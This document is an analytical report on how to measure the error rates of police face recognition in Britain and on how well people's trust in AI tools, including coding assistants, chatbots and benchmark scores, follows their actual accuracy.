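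### The test of Britain's police database

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The ministry published the results in December 2025 in the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*.

The laboratory used photos of 401 people from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Some photos looked like police mugshots, and the rest were selfies or came from phones and ordinary cameras. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with a photo of the same person in the gallery and 3,914 without one. It therefore knew whether each search should find a match and, if so, who it should be.

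Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches. An officer who tried it only on people he knew to be in the database would have found it almost perfect, but he would have missed the errors in non-mated searches. The table shows how often non-mated searches returned at least one stranger at each threshold (the false positive identification rate, or FPIR). The last row shows how often mated searches found the right person.

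| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
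| Right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a false match, compared with one in 1,000 for a white woman. A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then failed to find 13% of the Black people who were in the gallery, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people.

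A false match harms someone in the database, not the person police are searching for. The laboratory therefore estimated which groups the strangers ranked first would belong to if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the strangers ranked first. White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those strangers, still the largest group. The laboratory points out that who the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

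The real database holds about 19 million photos, roughly a hundred times as many as the test gallery. If false matches grew in proportion, an FPIR of 0.2% would become about 20%, although the figure would be lower if the database had a larger share of white men. The test photos were also much clearer than most security camera frames.

The laboratory's earlier work had already shown that results depend heavily on the threshold. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software that the London and South Wales forces use with street cameras. According to the police's own summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, differences between the groups were not statistically significant at some settings. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Mansfield told a parliamentary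 committee that a bias against Black people appeared at "low and easy thresholds," which he believed the police did not use.

A test can also fail to find a significant difference because it produced too few errors. In the Cognitec test, at a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory considered the numbers too small to assess. It had to use a looser threshold to measure the difference.

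### The threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads from "a once effective tactic," and the council reversed its decision the following month.

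We can estimate whether the lost leads were any good by assuming that the police's photos were as clear as the laboratory's and that the new threshold was no stricter than 0.90. The software would then have found at least 92% of the culprits who were in the database. Since only 14% of searches returned anyone under the new threshold, the culprit could have been in the database in at most about 15% of searches. So under the old threshold, at least 41 of every 56 searches with a possible match had returned only people other than the culprit.

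But police photos are often poor, and a correct match with a poor photo gets a low score. The stricter threshold may have discarded many correct matches, in which case the forces were right to complain. We can't tell from the number of leads which explanation is right. Police could have found out by taking a random sample of the searches that had lost their candidates and checking how many of those candidates were the culprit, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone did.

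The ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that it learned of the bias only about a week before the results came out (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it expected to bring into use in 2026. The laboratory tested an Idemia algorithm for a planned national service (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). But the police inspectorate still reported bias in November 2026. In the year to March 2026, 74% of searches returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. That is a higher share than before the brief change of threshold.

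The government plans a law on police use of face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. This body could require forces to measure their errors, but it would first have to decide which methods of measurement are acceptable.

### What an error-free record proves

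Police often defend a system by saying that they know of no errors. How much this proves depends on how many times they have used it and what share of its errors they would have noticed.

Suppose a force has used a system n times without an error. If the true error rate is p and the uses are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and any higher error rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p as about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

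After 100 uses without an error, the system's error rate could still be as high as 3%. A police force would need about 3,000 error-free uses to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. A single error raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of uses, so the force would then need about 4,700 uses to show this.

The rule also applies to the zeros in the laboratory's table. No false matches in 3,914 searches would put the limit at about 0.08%, but those searches used several photos of each person. If one photo of a woman resembles a stranger, her other photos probably do too. If we count people instead of photos, the limit is about 0.7% for all 401 and 5% for the 60 Black women, so the groups could still differ considerably at a threshold of 0.90.

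Everything so far assumes that someone notices every error. If users notice only a share d of them, the limit rises to about 3/(n × d).

| Uses without a known error | Limit if users notice every error | Limit if they notice half | Limit if they notice one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12% | No limit |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | About 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% |
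| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A detective who has followed up 100 leads and knows of no mistake may therefore be using a system that is wrong more than half the time. The 60% is the highest error rate that his record fails to rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. With 50 leads, he would have a reasonable chance of knowing of no mistake even if the system were always wrong.

The same formula shows that a clean record is compatible with about 3/d hidden errors, however many uses there have been. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey describe, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. There could have been about 60 if forces discover and report one wrongful arrest in 20, and about 3,000 if they discover and report one in 1,000. Nobody knows which share is realistic, so the absence of reports sets no useful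 limit on the number of wrongful arrests. That number also leaves out innocent people whom police questioned but did not arrest.

### Logs, audits and planted tests

A police force can't tell from its clean record how many errors it has missed. It has to look for them, and each way of looking has a drawback.

The obvious first step is to log every search, including those that led nowhere. Each entry should include the photo, the software version, the threshold, the reviewer's decision and how the case ended. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* lists 31,078 searches of the national database by London's Metropolitan Police in 2023–24 and 3,813 by Scotland's police. Those counts provide the denominator for an error rate, but they don't show how the searches turned out. At five minutes per entry, logging Britain's roughly 24,000 searches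 a month would take about 2,000 hours of work each month.

A log can record only what the police find out. If detectives mark every abandoned lead "unknown," the log will show only the few errors they already remember. Logging every search is still worthwhile, because nobody can draw a fair sample from an incomplete list. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that British forces don't always log their use of face recognition.

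Auditing a random sample of leads can fill in the unknown outcomes. Auditors reopen each lead, including those that detectives gave up on, and try to establish whether the person was the culprit. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 leads were wrong, but investigators knew of only 15. A random sample of 200 would contain about 60 wrong leads, giving an estimated error rate of 30%, plus or minus six percentage points. Auditors could also count how many of those wrong leads investigators already knew about. They would find about three, or one in 20, which is the share d needed to correct a clean record.

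The sample has to be random, because detectives choosing the cases would tend to pick ones with a clear ending. At a day's work per lead, 200 leads would occupy one detective for most of a year. Some leads would remain unsettled, so auditors should report the error rate as a range. If they settled 170 of the 200 and found 51 of those wrong, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from about 25%, if all the unsettled leads were right, to about 40%, if all of them were wrong. An audit can also involve new inquiries about innocent people whom the police had stopped suspecting, so auditors should start with records that the police already hold. Because the audit starts from leads, it doesn't count culprits whom the search missed.

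A force can measure both kinds of error by submitting photos of people whose identities it knows, as long as some of them are not in the gallery. Officers trying out a new product may search for a colleague whose photo they have just added, which can reveal a miss but not how the software responds to someone who is not in the gallery. A force could also use photos from old cases in which DNA identified the culprit, searching once with the culprit's other photos in the gallery and once with them hidden. But solved cases may have had better photos than unsolved ones, so this test could make the software seem more accurate than it is.

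Essex Police commissioned such a test for street cameras, described in Police Professional's *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera*. Researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans in use in Chelmsford. The system correctly identified only about half of the people on the watchlist, which could not have been found by counting alerts. False matches were very rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If race had made no difference, there would have been about a 4% chance that four or more of the six would be Black. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this, though six errors are too few to say how large the difference is.

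Sending a reviewer test photos raises another problem, since people are likely to be more careful when they know they are being tested. To avoid this, a blind proficiency test mixes invented cases into the reviewer's normal work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which runs the city's crime laboratory, has tested its examiners this way since 2015, so it is feasible in police work. The invented request needs a plausible crime and a detective willing to cooperate. It also needs a way to keep the result inside the unit, because the reviewer may name a real person who looks like the one in the photo.

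Blind tests accumulate slowly. A unit with ten reviewers who each get two a month would complete 240 in a year. If nobody made a mistake, the upper limit on the unit's error rate would be a little over 1%, but the limit for any one reviewer would be about 12%. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the invented cases.

The most important figure for a suspect is how often the software and the reviewer together name the wrong person. The National Physical Laboratory deliberately left reviewers out of its test, but the Home Office relies on them to catch the software's errors. We could try to estimate the combined error rate from separate results. At a threshold of 0.75, the software returned someone in 13.1% of non-mated searches, which are searches for people who are not in the database. Volunteers in the Homeland Security study accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. If reviewers accepted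 the software's false matches at the same rate, about 2.8% of non-mated searches would end in a false lead.

That multiplication is only a rough guide. A candidate list may contain several strangers, trained reviewers may do better than volunteers, and both the software and the reviewers may err more often with some groups than others. A joint test would send the same photos of people whose identities are known through the search, the reviewer and the investigating officer, and record the decision at each step. Edakoth and colleagues' method would be cheaper. A force could test its reviewers on the false matches that its own product scores highest, but it would have to repeat the test after a major software update, because the new version would produce different false matches.

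### What a reliability claim must state

Checking a claim about reliability requires knowing what the system did, under which conditions, and how anyone would have noticed a mistake. For example, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test states that, at the setting police used, the algorithm "would return a match in over 99% of searches" if the right person was in the gallery.

| Item | What the claim should state | What the Home Office states |
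|---|---|---|
| Task and version | What the system does, and which release | Searches of custody photos with Cognitec 5.5 |
| Conditions | Kind of photos, size of gallery, threshold | Only "the operational setting used by police" |
| Number of uses | Searches, and how many people they involved | Nothing (the laboratory gives 3,513 mated searches and 401 people) |
| Base rate | How often the person sought is in the gallery | Nothing |
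| Both error rates | Misses and false matches at the same threshold | Misses below 1%, no rate for false matches |
| How errors were found | Known answers, an audit, or complaints | Tests by a laboratory (which knew every answer) |
| Who checked | The tester, who paid, and which steps the test covered | An independent laboratory, commissioned by the Home Office, testing the algorithm only |

The claim is better than most. It names the software version, which matters because a newer one, 5.9, was already available. Cognitec said that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The evidence is also far stronger than any detective's memory, and the laboratory's full report includes some of what the summary omits.

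The missing threshold is a serious gap, but we can partly reconstruct it from the laboratory's results. The software found 97.4% of the people in the gallery at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so a claim of "over 99%" implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 2.7% at 0.80 and 32.6% at 0.70, and it would be 100% without any threshold.

Suppose the culprit is in the gallery in 20% of searches. At a threshold of 0.80, about 90% of the searches that return anyone would include the right person. At 0.70, only 43% would, though the Home Office could still truthfully claim "over 99%." Both shares would probably be lower in the real database because it contains far more strangers. The police know which threshold they use, but neither they nor the Home Office would tell Wilding and Boffey.

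## How well trust follows accuracy in other AI systems

Detectives seldom learn that a lead was wrong, so their view of face recognition could be a special case. Programmers get much faster feedback, because code from an AI tool usually either runs or fails, and the programmer who asked for it has to fix it when it fails.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared programmers' beliefs about their AI tools with measurements of how long their work took. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. The tasks came from large open-source projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

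Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. If a job would have taken 100 minutes without AI, a developer spent about 119 minutes on it but thought it would have taken about 150 without help.

These developers were otherwise fairly good at judging time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They also saw many of the tools' mistakes, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. But they did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Like the detective with an abandoned lead, they lacked the feedback that would have corrected them. Outside experts did even worse, with economists predicting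 that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine learning researchers predicting 38%.

The trial measured speed, not accuracy, and it was small. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, all of which left AI less room to help. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date.

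METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

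Both new estimates are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes AI probably was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup.

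*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the result for the returning developers as essentially unchanged. This appears to be a misreading of the sign, because a 19% slowdown had become an 18% speedup. Quoting the 2025 trial as a fact about current tools is a similar mistake, but the trial is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool helps or hinders their own work.

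Beliefs have since become more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

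The survey does not show that most respondents were wrong. METR thinks averages this high are plausible, and the tools had improved greatly since the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's staff may also have been too cautious because they remembered the trial so well.

Programmers may also miss the problems that their use of AI causes for other people. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. By May 2026, individual output was still up, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. A programmer who counts his own finished tasks sees the higher output but may miss many of the problems that his reviewers see.

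### How convincing an answer looks

Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only the answer to judge by. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but chatbots do not normally display these probabilities.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of that information reaches the user. People in the United States read questions with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

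To measure how well people could tell correct answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the explanations rated the correct answer higher only 59% or 60% of the time, while the models' internal probabilities ranked it higher about 75% to 78% of the time. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

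Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, people trusted long explanations most, short ones less, and a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" least. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

The overconfidence arose partly because the researchers deliberately included many exam questions on which the models were unsure. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. A participant who expected a model to do as well as it does on an ordinary exam would have overrated it here.

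Overrating the models also did little harm in this experiment. When participants gave their own answers to the exam questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They would have scored slightly better by always following the model, so people can overestimate a model's accuracy and still, if anything, rely on it too little.

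### People who abandon a better algorithm

Too little trust can do just as much harm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business students had done, based on their applications, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than that of a statistical model making the same predictions for the students, and almost twice as large for the states.

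Some participants first watched the model make 10 or 15 predictions and learned the right answer after each one. Others saw only human predictions, or none. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future predictions or on a person's, usually their own. In all four studies that made this comparison, people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

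Most participants who watched both the model and a person make predictions saw the model do better, but they still chose it less often than participants who had never seen it predict. In all four studies, watching the model reduced people's confidence in it, whereas watching a human make larger errors significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's predictions, compared with $1.38 from their own.

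Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This is compatible with Dietvorst's earlier result, because those participants also had more confidence in the model than in humans until they saw it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that researchers often cite the earlier work as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which it did not test.

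The visibility of errors may explain why people trust some AI systems too little and others too much. Dietvorst's participants saw every mistake the model made, next to the right answer, and trusted it too little. Investigators who use face recognition see few of its mistakes, and METR's developers could not see the time they were losing, which may be why both groups trusted their tools too much. None of these experiments varied the visibility of errors while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

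Detroit's face searches fell sharply after its wrongful arrests. The city's legal settlement and stricter rules are a simpler explanation for this than algorithm aversion. A police force that gave up a useful tool after one notorious mistake would have the same problem as one that never noticed its mistakes, because neither force's reliance would follow the tool's error rate.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. Limiting the size of these adjustments matters because reviewers who can freely overrule a system more accurate than they are will often make its results worse, as participants in the face-matching experiments did.

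### Does it help to state the accuracy?

Publishing an error rate might correct both kinds of misplaced trust. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how much attention people pay to one. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters had wanted to see their dates again. After each guess, people saw an algorithm's prediction and could change their answers.

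Some people read that the algorithm had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions. Those who read 90% or 95% switched to the algorithm's answer more often than the rest. After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the algorithm had got 16 (80%) right. From then on, the stated figure had much less influence, explaining little more than 1% of the variation in how often people switched, down from about 6%.

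Participants probably discounted the stated accuracy too quickly. The researchers had measured it on 500 cases, while each participant saw only 20. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a score of 16 was little reason to doubt the 90%. In practice, however, a stated figure may come from easier conditions than the user's own, as NIST's mugshot results do. Users are then right to give weight to their own experience, although 20 cases are too few to show whether the difference is real.

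In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the researchers showed participants an algorithm that was right in 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions. People who saw higher accuracy followed the algorithm more in the next 20, whatever its advertised accuracy. So experience can bring trust closer to accuracy when people get a complete and correct count of how often the algorithm was right. Yin and colleagues gave everyone this count on a feedback screen, but police investigators get no comparable feedback.

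Users also can't tell from an overall error rate which answers to reject, as the face-matching experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed. A confidence figure for each answer could help. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that showing a model's confidence changed how accurate people believed it to be, but the model's stated and observed accuracy had more influence on whether they followed its advice.

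Steyvers and colleagues tested the same idea with words, having the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." People gave higher ratings when the wording was more confident. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal probability by keeping only the ratings of explanations in which the two agreed. In this simulation, people's ratings followed the models' accuracy more closely and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

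Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They could now recognize a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it with a better one. Such a warning might be more useful in work where people can look for more evidence. For example, a detective who knows that a match is doubtful can check an alibi without knowing who the culprit is.

The wording helps only if it reflects the model's uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that every model tested, including GPT-5.4, described risks in a narrow range of moderate terms, however uncertain the underlying numbers were. Some of this may be sensible caution, since the scoring penalized models for avoiding extreme words. But readers can't use the wording to tell a safe answer from a risky one if both come with much the same cautious phrase.

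### When a benchmark overstates reliability

Developers usually support claims about language models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks avoid the problems of memory and selective feedback, but people can still conclude more from a score than it supports.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The researchers put each question to each model six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four versions four times.

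The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They would get all 16 tries right for only 86% of the groups, on average. The table gives results for some of the 18 models. The last column shows the result expected from the single-try score if every try had the same independent chance of failing.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Prediction if errors were random |
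|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

Much of the drop is arithmetic, because 16 successes in a row are harder to achieve than one. The models did much better than they would have if their errors had been random, since their mistakes were concentrated on a small number of questions. The single-try score is correct, but it doesn't measure what a company needs to know if it wants to run a task thousands of times without supervision. Small differences between models also grow when every try must succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on all 16.

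When a model's errors are concentrated on certain questions, asking again rarely reveals them. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of single tries and right four times in a row in 97.5% of cases, so when it was wrong, it was nearly always wrong again. Asking another model can fail too. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as is agreement between a reviewer and a witness, who can both be fooled by the same lookalike.

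Kelly and colleagues gave one version of each question to four people, who were right 91% of the time, even after the researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. The leading models did better than that on single tries. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right, so the test doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people.

The scores are also a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use. The test includes only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so ordinary questions are probably easier. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and someone who uses a model only for text would see far fewer of these errors.

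Other benchmarks may make models look better than they are. The best-known reason is contamination, where the test questions, or very similar ones, were in the model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 new questions and keep 432 of them private, much as NIST keeps its test photos secret.

Their results suggest that recall can hide a model's errors. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the solution to a well-known puzzle even though the question differed in an important detail. A benchmark containing the original puzzle would have counted that solution as correct. Becker and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster. The task was to write a very basic web server, and the training data probably contained many similar programs.

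Even a benchmark with new questions can test the wrong thing. Becker and colleagues reported early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a requested change in the projects they studied, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automatic test of the core function would have passed this work, although the project's maintainers would have sent it back.

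It is also hard to say how much a higher score matters. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which every point represents the same improvement. A rise from 96% to 98% halves the number of errors on the test, but a user whose work consists of the kinds of cases the system still gets wrong would notice no improvement.

### Failures that no test included

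Kelly and colleagues chose which abilities their benchmark would test by looking at widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which people showed new models failing at elementary tasks. They then wrote new questions for each ability and counted the errors. The anecdotes could not show how often the models failed, but without them the researchers might not have thought to test such simple things. Designers can test only for the kinds of failure they anticipate, and users keep finding new uses for these systems.

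Anecdotes can also expose a flaw in a careful experiment. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR could not have seen this in the measured times, because those jobs never entered the data. It learned from its surveys how common the practice was, and concluded that its trial was missing the tasks where AI helped most.

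But a benchmark built from anecdotes has some of their bias. People share mistakes that are funny or absurd, and Kelly and colleagues made "shock value" one of their criteria for choosing questions. A chatbot that miscounts coffee mugs is more likely to go viral than one that gets a date slightly wrong in a long summary, although the wrong date may do more harm.

### Where the comparison with face recognition fails

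A face search has one correct result, either a particular person or nobody, but many requests to a language model have no single right answer. A letter can be clear but too long, and a program can work but be hard to maintain. Even on Kelly's short questions, about 40% of the failures were nearly right, such as a count that was off by one. Most of this work therefore has no exact equivalent of a miss or a false match, and a single error rate depends on an unstated judgement about what counts as good enough.

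Language models also lack a threshold that would let a user trade one kind of error for another. Hedging and refusing to answer have a similar purpose, but users have little control over them, and they vary between companies' models. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show which models' hedging was more informative.

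Users can adjust how long many models reason before answering. More reasoning can make answers more accurate, whereas a stricter threshold only makes the model more selective. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 tries fell from 80.5% on the high setting to 63.1% on low, mostly because of questions on mathematics and following rules. Its score on pictures barely changed. Someone who quotes a model's reliability therefore has to name the setting too.

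Users of AI can sometimes check a result immediately, which a detective usually can't. A programmer can run the code, and anyone can count the mugs in a picture. Steyvers's participants were more like the detective, because most of them didn't know enough to answer the exam questions themselves. Experience is probably a better guide to accuracy when checking is easy. But METR's developers could check the code they received and still misjudged whether the tools saved them time.

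Language models change much faster than most police software, so their measured error rates go out of date sooner. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the share of question groups with all 16 tries right rose from 50% to 74%. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to a newer model. A user who had spent several months learning the old model's weaknesses would have had to learn the new model's, and might not have noticed the change.
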